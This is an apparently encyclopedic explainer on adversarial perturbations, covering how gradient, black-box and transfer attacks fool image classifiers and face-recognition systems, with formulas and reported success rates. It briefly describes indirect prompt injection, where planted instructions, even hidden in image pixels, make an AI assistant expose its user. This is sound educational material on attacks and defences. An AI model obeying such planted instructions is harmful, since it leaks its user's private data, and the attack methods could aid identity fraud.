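# Adversarial perturbations and privacy: inputs altered to make recognition and surveillance systems err

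## What adversarial perturbations are and when they concern privacy

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output while a person notices little or nothing amiss. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likens such inputs to "optical illusions for machines". In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) add faint noise to a photograph of a pig. The picture still looks like the same pig, but an image-recognition model labels it an airliner. The noise looks random, but somebody has to work out its pattern, because truly random noise rarely has this effect.

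Mislabelling a pig is harmless, but the same kind of model also recognises faces. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) lists uses that range from unlocking phones to airport identity checks and police investigations. A perturbation could be useful to someone who does not want a camera or website to identify them, and to a fraudster who wants to pass as someone else.

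*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes poisoning attacks, which interfere with training, from evasion attacks, which come after it. A poisoner inserts or changes training examples so that the model learns something false. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks, which change only the input to a finished model. One company may run a recogniser on a photograph from the open web, and another may add the same photograph to a training set. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of perturbations that protect the owner of an image, therefore treats protection against recognition and protection against training as separate families of methods.

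### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Most image classifiers give a probability for each category, say 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, and label the image with the most probable one. The model calculates these probabilities from the pixel values, using adjustable numbers called parameters.

Training sets the parameters with the help of a loss, a single number for how wrong the output is on a given example. If the picture shows a cat and the model gives "cat" a high probability, the loss is low. Training changes the parameters to bring the loss down over a great many examples. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the picture to push the loss up. In the notation of Mądry's lecture, with θ for the parameters, x for the picture, y for the correct label and δ for the perturbation:

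training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

attack: choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Without it, the attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) tested ways of protecting photographs from face recognition and gave one standard attack a budget of 16/255, so none of those numbers could change by more than 16.

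The attacker uses the gradient to find a good δ. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. This shows the attacker in which direction to change the image, and practical methods differ mostly in the number and size of the steps they take.

Computing a gradient directly requires the model's parameters, to which the attacker has full access in a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and read its outputs. They can estimate the gradient from many outputs, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model of their own and rely on transfer, the tendency of a change that misleads one model to mislead another. Some attacks fall between the two types, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its parameters.

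Security researchers value white-box tests because they expose the worst case. A system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it should also withstand a weaker one. Zhang and colleagues point out that black-box results matter more when the "attacker" is a person protecting a photograph, who can hardly ever inspect the service that will process it. A perturbation that works only with white-box access is of little use to that person.

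### How a face-recognition system reaches a match

The classifier in the pig example picks from a fixed list of labels. A face-recognition system must handle people who were never in its training data, so it measures how similar two faces are. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. Suppose somebody submits a woman's holiday photograph to such a system.

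The detector finds her face in the scene. To align the face, the software estimates the position of five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), then rotates, scales and shifts the image until they sit as close as possible to the fixed positions of a standard template. Next it crops away everything outside the template. The result is often only 112 × 112 pixels, from a phone photograph of perhaps 3,000 × 4,000, and no longer shows hairs or skin pores. A perturbation spread over the original photograph has to survive these steps before it reaches the recognition network.

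That network, the feature extractor, turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. (The National Academies call this list a "template" too, which can be confused with the pattern used for alignment.) Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. An embedding is itself private information because a specialist can, with some effort, turn it back into an image that somewhat resembles the face.

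The comparator takes the embedding of the new photograph and one already on file and computes their similarity. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If a and b are the two embeddings, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions, then

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. No two photographs of a face are identical, so the system cannot require an exact match, as it would for a password. It treats two faces as the same person when their similarity is above a cut-off called the match threshold.

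A phone makes this comparison once, against its owner's face, which is called verification, while a police search makes it against every entry in a database, which is called identification. The National Academies report that the leading identification algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9% of searches through mugshots of 12 million people. Those mugshots were standardised pictures of cooperative subjects, and accuracy drops sharply without such conditions.

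The false-accept rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, NIST's evaluations call this the false match rate, and the share of same-person comparisons that fail to match is the false non-match rate. Raising the threshold for a match lowers the first rate and raises the second. Studies of photo protection commonly set the threshold for a false-accept rate of 1%. That is tolerable for a single comparison but very loose for a search, since a database of 10,000 strangers would yield about a hundred false matches. The rate at a given threshold can also change with how the images are prepared. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that thresholds widely used since 2021 gave a false-accept rate of roughly 1% on aligned crops but 2.3 to 5.4% on whole photographs.

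An attacker can alter an image to dodge recognition or to impersonate someone else. Dodging succeeds when the image's similarity to the person's own pictures falls below the threshold, or when the detector finds no face. Impersonation succeeds when the image's similarity to a chosen other person rises above the threshold. A stricter threshold therefore makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Dodging is called an untargeted attack, because any wrong answer is enough, and impersonation is called a targeted one.

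An altered photograph can match a stranger and still match its owner, because the two similarities are separate numbers and both can be above the threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhou and others in which black-box impersonation succeeded but dodging failed. A high impersonation score is therefore weak evidence that a method hides anyone.

### Who attacks and who is harmed

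The NIST taxonomy classes evasion as a violation of a system's integrity, because the system no longer does its job correctly. It uses "privacy compromise" for leaks of restricted information, such as a model's training data or documents the model can access. Under that scheme, an altered portrait that defeats a face search would not count as a privacy attack. It still affects privacy because of what the system is for, and this happens in three main ways.

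A person who alters their own image to avoid identification is technically the attacker, since they want the model to fail. Zhang and colleagues reverse the usual names, calling the image's owner the protector and the operator of the unwanted recogniser the adversary. The protector controls the photograph only until its release. After that, the adversary can compress it, filter it or develop a countermeasure, and the protector cannot recompute the perturbation on copies already in circulation.

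Whether a perturbation harms anyone depends on who was searching and why. A company that collects faces without consent loses something it arguably had no right to, but the same perturbation could hinder a legitimate search for a suspect. It may also harm a bystander, because if the altered face lands near a stranger's embedding, the system matches it to the stranger. For this reason, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, require that a protected face match nobody else either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking. The count concerns misidentification in general, not perturbations,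 but it gives an idea of the harm a mistaken match can do.

**An impostor alters their image to pass as another person.** This attacker harms the person whose identity they use and whoever relies on the check. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, many of them by people seeking pandemic unemployment benefits. In a later case, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man got fake driver's licences past the service while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues classify all of this as evasion, but masks, wigs, deepfakes and other people's photographs are disguises and forgeries rather than computed perturbations. These cases show that people will attack face checks for money, but they are little evidence of whether computed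 perturbations would work better than disguises or forgeries.

**A third party alters content so that a system exposes its own user.** The user has altered nothing and may never learn of the attack. An AI assistant reads web pages, messages and images for someone, often with access to that person's files. An outsider who controls one of those items can plant instructions in it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and NIST does list it under privacy compromise. A perturbation can carry the instructions in an image's pixels instead of in readable text.

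Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, described an earlier, related attack in which a voicemail or television advertisement sounds innocent to the people in the room but makes a voice assistant unlock the security system. They questioned how realistic this was, since it requires a listener whose suspicion matters and a device that does not confirm the order aloud. They also considered a harasser who alters a compromising picture of someone to get it past a platform's automatic filter, which can harm that person even if they do not use the platform.

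### Invisible changes and visible patterns

The harasser's picture only has to show the victim clearly, even if it looks altered. Gilmer and colleagues turned observations like this into a scale of what an attacker may do to an input. At the strict end, nobody can tell the altered input from the original. The next level allows noticeable changes that preserve the content, as when a pirate crops a boxing broadcast to get it past a copyright filter and viewers tolerate the result. Further along, the input only has to look unsuspicious and need not resemble any original. *SoK* (2024), a later systematisation of the research, uses the same scale and notes that the field began at the strict end and took up unsuspicious inputs more recently.

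Gilmer's group looked for a real security threat in which the change had to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. Evidence from practice is consistent with this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, not by elaborate computation.

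Photo protection seems to be a partial exception. Someone who posts a portrait wants friends to see it, so a small perturbation bound ε makes sense to keep the altered photo close to the original, even though no one is comparing the two.

A faint perturbation makes much less sense for a person walking past a camera, who can change only what is in front of the lens, not the camera's pixels. Distance, lighting, sensor noise and video compression would obscure the pattern. The usual alternative is an adversarial patch, a plainly visible printed pattern that a computer has optimised to make a model err. The patch may cover only a limited area, such as the frame of a pair of glasses, but the colours there can change as much as the printer allows. Makeup and projected light can serve the same purpose.

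Such a pattern may look to a passer-by like loud fashion or an odd pair of spectacles. Wei and colleagues count conspicuousness and social drawbacks among the factors that determine whether anyone can use a physical method, however well it fools the software. A patch that defeats the recogniser does little to help its wearer if it also attracts a security guard.

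## Attacks on image classifiers: how a perturbation is computed

Researchers studied evasion of spam filters before they studied evasion of image classifiers. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces the work back to 2004, when Dalvi and others showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each feature of the message.

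*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to any classifier whose score has a gradient. The classifier computes a score g(x) for a file x and labels the file malicious if the score is above zero. The attacker changes the file step by step, using the gradient to lower the score. If a step takes the file further from the original than a fixed limit, the attacker moves it back to that limit.

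They tested this on a detector of malicious PDF files, which counted keywords in each file's internal structure. The attack only added keywords, because adding them is easy but removing them can break the file. With five to ten additions, almost every malicious file got past a linear classifier that was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. An attacker who had no access to the classifier's parameters, and trained a substitute on just 100 files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, because their score was nearly flat away from the boundary between the two classes and the gradient there gave the attacker almost no guidance. Adding a term that pulled the file towards typical harmless files let many of the stalled attacks make progress, which showed that the networks had looked safer partly because the first attack was weak.

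Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change δ that would give a picture x a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that the model labels x + δ as t, with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Solving this exactly is hard, because a label jumps from one value to another and gives no hint of how close the picture is to the jump. The group therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss for that label, which changes smoothly:

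minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(θ, x + δ, t), with the same limits on pixel values

The constant c sets how much weight is given to keeping the change small relative to keeping the loss low. They ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimisation routine, for several values of c.

The method worked on every network studied. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", though a person could still recognize the original subject of each. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, while computed perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

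### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS was slow, since it had to solve a fresh optimisation problem for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss for the correct label y, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. The attacker needs only one gradient calculation, of the kind used in training.

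The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On the scale of the network's inputs, that ε is about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

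Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small change matters because an image has so many pixels. The arithmetic is easy to follow in a linear classifier, such as one that decides whether a picture shows a panda. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then turns the score into a probability. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, three for each pixel. Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01 and the picture scores +3, which means a 95% probability of "panda".

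The attacker moves each input by 1/255, the smallest step in the image file: down if its weight is positive, up if its weight is negative. One such move lowers the score by about 0.00004, which is negligible. But all the moves lower it, so together they take off

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The score falls from +3 to about −2.9, and the probability of "panda" from 95% to 5%.

Random noise of the same size would raise the score at about half the inputs and lower it at the others, so the changes would mostly cancel. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, the noise would typically shift the score by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the attack would. The attack also has less effect when there are fewer inputs. On a grey 28 × 28 picture with the same weights, it would lower the score by just 0.03.

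Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear because designers choose components that behave almost linearly and so are easy to train. Their main evidence was the success of their one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack made a network misclassify 87% of the images and assign its wrong labels an average probability of 97%.

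Later tests of the linear account gave mixed results. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the target label's score along the straight line from an original picture to its adversarial version and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. Both findings can be true, since a line with many small kinks can still be nearly straight overall. Linearity seems to explain well why tiny changes add up, but it is not a complete theory of adversarial examples. Other researchers explain them by the features that models learn from their training data, an idea that matters most for transfer.

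Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples occupy wide, continuous regions. Szegedy's group had suggested that they lie in tiny pockets scattered among normal pictures, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow's group found that once they moved a picture far enough in the right direction, almost any larger step in that direction also gave a wrong label, so an attacker has to find a good direction but not an exact point.

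### Many small steps

The gradient at the original picture is only a local guide. As the picture changes, the best direction for a given pixel can reverse, and a single large step takes no account of this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard remedy. In their version, an attacker who wants any wrong label proceeds as follows:

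1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Wherever a value is now more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. Also keep it within the valid range for an image. This is the "projection".
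5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

As a formula, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)))

For CIFAR-10, the group limited the change to each pixel value to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and used steps of 2. A value that starts at 100 and is pushed up at every step reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come back down.

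The extra steps help most against a network that resists the single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues trained one such network on adversarial examples, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. One gradient-sign step reduced that to 56.1%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 45.8%. An evaluation that used only the single step would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

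PGD can still get stuck, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and the method climbs whichever one is nearby. To test how much this mattered, the group restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test pictures. It reached many different peaks, but they were all about equally high. From these experiments, the group conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that some isolated, much higher peak might exist. Later variants add momentum or combine several models, mainly to improve transfer.

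### Looking for the smallest change

PGD fixes the budget and does as much damage as it can within it. Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy's question of how small a change is enough. They minimise

‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second measures how far the picture is from getting the target label t:

f(x') = max( max{Z(x')ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x')ₜ , −κ )

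Z(x')ᵢ is the model's raw score for label i, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose the target label, "gibbon", has a raw score of 4, and the highest other score is 9, for "panda". Then f is 5. It falls to zero when the two scores are equal, and with κ = 0 it can't fall any further. A larger κ makes the optimiser continue until "gibbon" leads by that margin, which produces a more confident error but requires a larger change to the image.

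Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f. The worst, the ordinary training loss used in most earlier attacks, needed about three times as much distortion as the best. Its gradient is tiny near a picture that the model classifies confidently and grows very steeply further away, so no single value of c works well for the whole search. Their attack uses binary search to choose c. To keep pixel values valid without clipping them, it writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w. At the end it rounds to whole pixel steps, which could undo some perturbations because they are so small.

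They developed the method to test defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded every time, and none took more than a few minutes per picture, so the extra computation would not much hinder someone who wants to alter a handful of photographs.

The method as they published it is targeted. In the gradient-sign methods, targeted and untargeted attacks differ by one sign. The untargeted attacker increases the loss for the correct label, and the targeted attacker decreases the loss for the chosen one:

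x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, t))

An attack is harder when the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier must give. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.004, on average, to get any wrong label. The limit rose to 0.006 for a label picked at random and 0.01 for the hardest label they tried. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, these changes are about 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The fast gradient sign method always produced some wrong label but produced a randomly picked one only 2% of the time, while an attack that took several smaller steps did so 99% of the time. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the attacker's goal and the number of steps.

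### Estimating a direction from queries

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with random noise patterns. The attacker adds a faint pattern u to the picture, submits it, then subtracts the same pattern and submits it again. If the target label is more probable with the pattern added, the picture should move slightly towards u, and otherwise away from it. Averaging over n patterns gives an estimated gradient,

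g ≈ 1/(2nh) · Σ [P(t | x + h·uᵢ) − P(t | x − h·uᵢ)] · uᵢ

where P is the probability the model reports for the target label and h is a small number that sets how faint the patterns are. The attacker then runs PGD with g in place of the true gradient.

Many services report less than this. If the attacker sees a score only for the top label, submitting the original picture gives no information about the target label. The group therefore started from a photograph of the target class and gradually moved it towards the original, keeping the target label on top. When the service gave no scores, they added random noise to the current picture many times and used how often the target label was still returned as a substitute score.

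They tested all three situations on an ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target labels and a budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attack still worked when the scores were hidden, but it took more than 200 times as many queries. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image-checking service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the median attack would have cost roughly $28 if the classifier returned all its probabilities and $6,500 if it returned only labels. They also carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only a few top labels.

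*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) made better use of labels alone. Small random changes to a picture are informative only near the boundary between two labels, where about half of them produce each label, because farther away they all leave the label unchanged. The attack therefore starts from a picture with the wrong label and uses binary search to find the boundary between it and the original. There it tries many small random changes, scoring each +1 if the wrong label remains and −1 if it doesn't. The average of the changes, weighted by these scores, approximates the gradient direction. The attacker takes a step in that direction, searches back towards the original until the picture is again at the boundary, and repeats. With each round the picture tends to look more like the original while keeping its wrong label.

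An earlier method, the Boundary Attack, also made random moves but discarded those after which the classifier no longer gave the wrong label. Chen and colleagues used those moves too, since they also help to estimate which direction to move, and needed significantly fewer queries.

A service can make this kind of attack inconvenient by limiting requests. Google's limit at the time was 1,800 a minute, so 2.7 million queries would take 25 hours. An operator can also treat many nearly identical pictures as a sign of fraud. A more basic problem for someone protecting their own photograph is that they would have to send thousands of copies of their face to the service they want to avoid.

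### How invisible the changes are

Most studies limit the size of a perturbation and call the result imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner describe three measures of size. L₀ counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much. L₂ is the overall distance that Szegedy's group minimised, and it can stay small when many pixels change slightly. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and the budget ε usually limits this measure.

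None of these three norms measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel can produce large values of all three, though hardly anyone would notice. A faint ripple has a small L∞ norm, but it may be easy to spot in a clear sky and invisible in foliage.

Perceptual distances are meant to match human judgments of similarity more closely. The structural similarity index compares local patterns of brightness and contrast instead of individual pixels. Learned measures, such as LPIPS, pass both pictures through a neural network and compare its internal responses. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if two pictures that look identical to people can produce very different responses in a neural network, then distance inside a network is not a reliable measure of how different pictures look to people.

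The remaining option is to ask people. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that take both images and text, includes two such tests. In one, participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean pictures and labeled each as altered or clean. They identified 42% of the altered ones at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. They knew some pictures had been altered, so a casual viewer would probably notice fewer.

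In the other test, ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with ε = 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Perturbations within the same pixel limit can therefore differ greatly in how noticeable they are. Because all 40 pictures were altered and participants had to choose exactly half, the percentages only rank the attacks. An attack with a low percentage was harder to see than the others, but most people might still notice it.

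In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether perturbations influence people's judgments, rather than whether people notice them. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more errors when the perturbation pushed towards the wrong label than when the researchers added the same perturbation upside down. However, the budget of 32 was large, and the pattern may simply have covered up useful details.

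The later experiments used perturbation budgets from 2 to 16 and gave people unlimited time to look. In one, each of 389 participants saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette. One version had a perturbation computed to make neural networks classify it as a cat, and the other had one computed to make them classify it as a truck. Participants had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

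If the perturbations had no influence, people should have split evenly between the two pictures. At ε = 2, they chose the version the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the perturbation budget and averaged about five to seven percentage points above chance across all budgets. People cannot just have been picking the more distorted picture, because their answers to the cat and truck questions differed for the same pair.

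Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people and machines respond alike to adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often guess a machine's wrong label, but many of the pictures had obvious alterations or were entirely artificial. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) reported that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of pictures and answers. Veerabadran's group avoided some of these problems by using subtle changes to natural photographs and closely matched comparisons. They also found a much more modest effect, a small but consistent bias across hundreds of people in a task designed to reveal it.

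This weakens the strongest claim of invisibility, that the perturbation is meaningless noise to a human viewer, because people evidently pick up some of the signal even at two steps out of 255. Still, participants made relatively few errors when they only had to classify a single altered image, even at ε = 16. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) likewise reports that earlier comparisons generally found systematic differences between people and models, with both limited and unlimited viewing time. Veerabadran's pictures showed animals and objects, so it remains open whether such perturbations also make one face look slightly more like another to people.

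### From class scores to embeddings

Against a face-recognition system, the attacker replaces the class score with the similarity between two embeddings. Let E(x) be the embedding of photograph x. Let r be another photograph of the same person, v a photograph of someone the attacker wants to imitate, and τ the match threshold. Then

dodging: choose δ to minimise cos(E(x + δ), E(r))

impersonation: choose δ to maximise cos(E(x + δ), E(v))

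in both cases with no entry of δ larger than ε.

The methods described above carry over with little change. Biggio's attack works on any score with a gradient, and cos(E(x + δ), E(r)) − τ is such a score: positive for a match and negative otherwise. PGD follows the gradient of the similarity, down for dodging and up for impersonation. To look for the smallest sufficient change in the manner of Carlini and Wagner, a person who wants to dodge would minimise

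‖δ‖ₚ + c · max( cos(E(x + δ), E(r)) − τ , −κ )

A problem specific to embeddings arises when someone has only one photograph and uses it as its own reference, so that r = x. The similarity is then exactly 1, its maximum, and the gradient at a smooth maximum is zero, so an attack that starts from the unaltered picture has no direction to follow. PGD's random start solves this because even a slight shift away from the maximum gives a usable gradient.

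Stopping as soon as the similarity falls below the threshold is also risky. Suppose τ is 0.30 and a perturbation lowers the similarity from 0.70 to 0.29. The system no longer reports a match, but it would if the operator lowered the threshold to 0.25 or held another photograph of the person that resembled the altered one more closely. Biggio and colleagues made the same point about malware. A small adjustment is enough to catch a file that only just crosses the boundary, so the attacker should push the score as far as the limit allows. For faces, the attacker can also minimise the average similarity to several photographs of the person instead of one.

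Computing δ this way requires the gradient of E. A person posting a photograph rarely has that gradient, so they usually compute δ on a surrogate model.

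## Attacks through substitute models: why perturbations transfer

Szegedy's group noticed as early as 2013 that a perturbation computed for one network often misled another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack on commercial services. They had no access to the target's parameters and saw only the label it returned for each input. Their surrogate, which they called a substitute, was a model they trained to imitate the target:

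1. Collect a small set of inputs, for example ten handwritten copies of each digit.
2. Submit every input to the target and record the label it returns.
3. Train the substitute on these inputs and labels.
4. From each input x, make a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)). F(x) is the probability the substitute gives to the recorded label, and λ is a small step size.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 2.

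Step 4 picks inputs in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because more labels are useful there. Substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. The set doubles in each round, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the group later extended only a random selection of the inputs.

Researchers tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and got access to a trained network without seeing its design. A substitute whose training began with 150 other digits produced adversarial examples that the MetaMind network misclassified 84% of the time. A second substitute, which began with 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Against classifiers hosted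 by Amazon and Google, the researchers used a much simpler substitute, a logistic regression, and the attack succeeded 96% and 89% of the time, respectively. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that 800 queries to the target were enough to train this substitute.

These rates are a poor guide to how well such attacks would work against face recognition. The researchers had set up the classifiers in their own accounts, and the MetaMind network only distinguished ten digits. The MetaMind attack also changed pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A thick white digit on a black background stays legible after such a change, but few people would want to post a portrait altered that heavily.

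The substitute did not have to be a close copy of the target. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least about as well as those from two substitutes with 71%. The group also tried nine network designs for the substitute against one digit classifier and concluded that the choice had a limited effect. Their figures seem to show a larger effect, since transfer ranged from 43% to 76% and the best substitute had the same design as the target.

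Perturbations also transfer between different kinds of model, though not equally well in both directions. In the digit experiments of *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, misclassified 87% of the examples computed for a logistic regression. A deep network was the most resistant, misclassifying 1% to 38% of the examples, depending on which model they were computed for.

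### A chosen wrong label

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, built their attacks without querying the target network. They took five networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, computed perturbations for 100 photographs on one network and tested them on the others. When any wrong label counted as success, the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the pictures. When the attack aimed at a particular label, they returned that label for at most 4%.

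To see why, the group mapped the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. They changed the image along one network's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it, and recorded every network's label at each point of the resulting plane. All five networks stopped labelling the fish correctly at roughly the same places, so a perturbation that made one network err usually made the others err too. Beyond that boundary, the networks' labels differed from one another. Each network gave at most 21 of its 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane, so most target labels did not appear there.

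Attacking several models at once, called an ensemble attack, helped considerably. With Pₖ(t | x) for the probability that model k gives to the target label t, the attacker solves

minimise −log( Σₖ aₖ · Pₖ(t | x + δ) )

where the weights aₖ add up to 1. Liu's group computed perturbations on four networks and tested them on the fifth. It now returned the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the pictures, and when any wrong label would do, it misclassified at least 94%.

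The researchers also submitted pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with its own set of labels and unknown training data. They judged that 18% of the targeted pictures made with the ensemble received labels close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those made with a single network. When they altered a photograph of rosehips to be labelled "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

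The perturbations were large by later standards. The root-mean-square change per pixel value was about 23 steps out of 255 for the single-network attacks and 30 for the targeted ensemble attacks. With a budget of ε = 16, the root-mean-square change cannot exceed 16.

Face recognition does not choose among labels, so dodging does not necessarily transfer more easily than impersonation. The experiments by Zhou and others mentioned earlier suggest that impersonation transfers more easily.

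### Momentum and random resizing

An attacker with one surrogate faces a trade-off. A single gradient step transfers fairly well but often fails on the surrogate itself. Many small steps nearly always fool the surrogate but transfer worse. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare this to overfitting: the repeated steps adapt the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that no other model shares. Their remedy, MI-FGSM (the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), keeps a running total of past gradients and follows that total. Starting from g₀ = 0, each round computes

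gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ determines how much of the running total of past gradients the attack keeps in each round. With μ = 0, it uses only the current gradient. The attack divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values so that a round with an unusually large gradient doesn't dominate the total. The step size α is ε divided by the number of rounds, which keeps the total perturbation within the budget ε.

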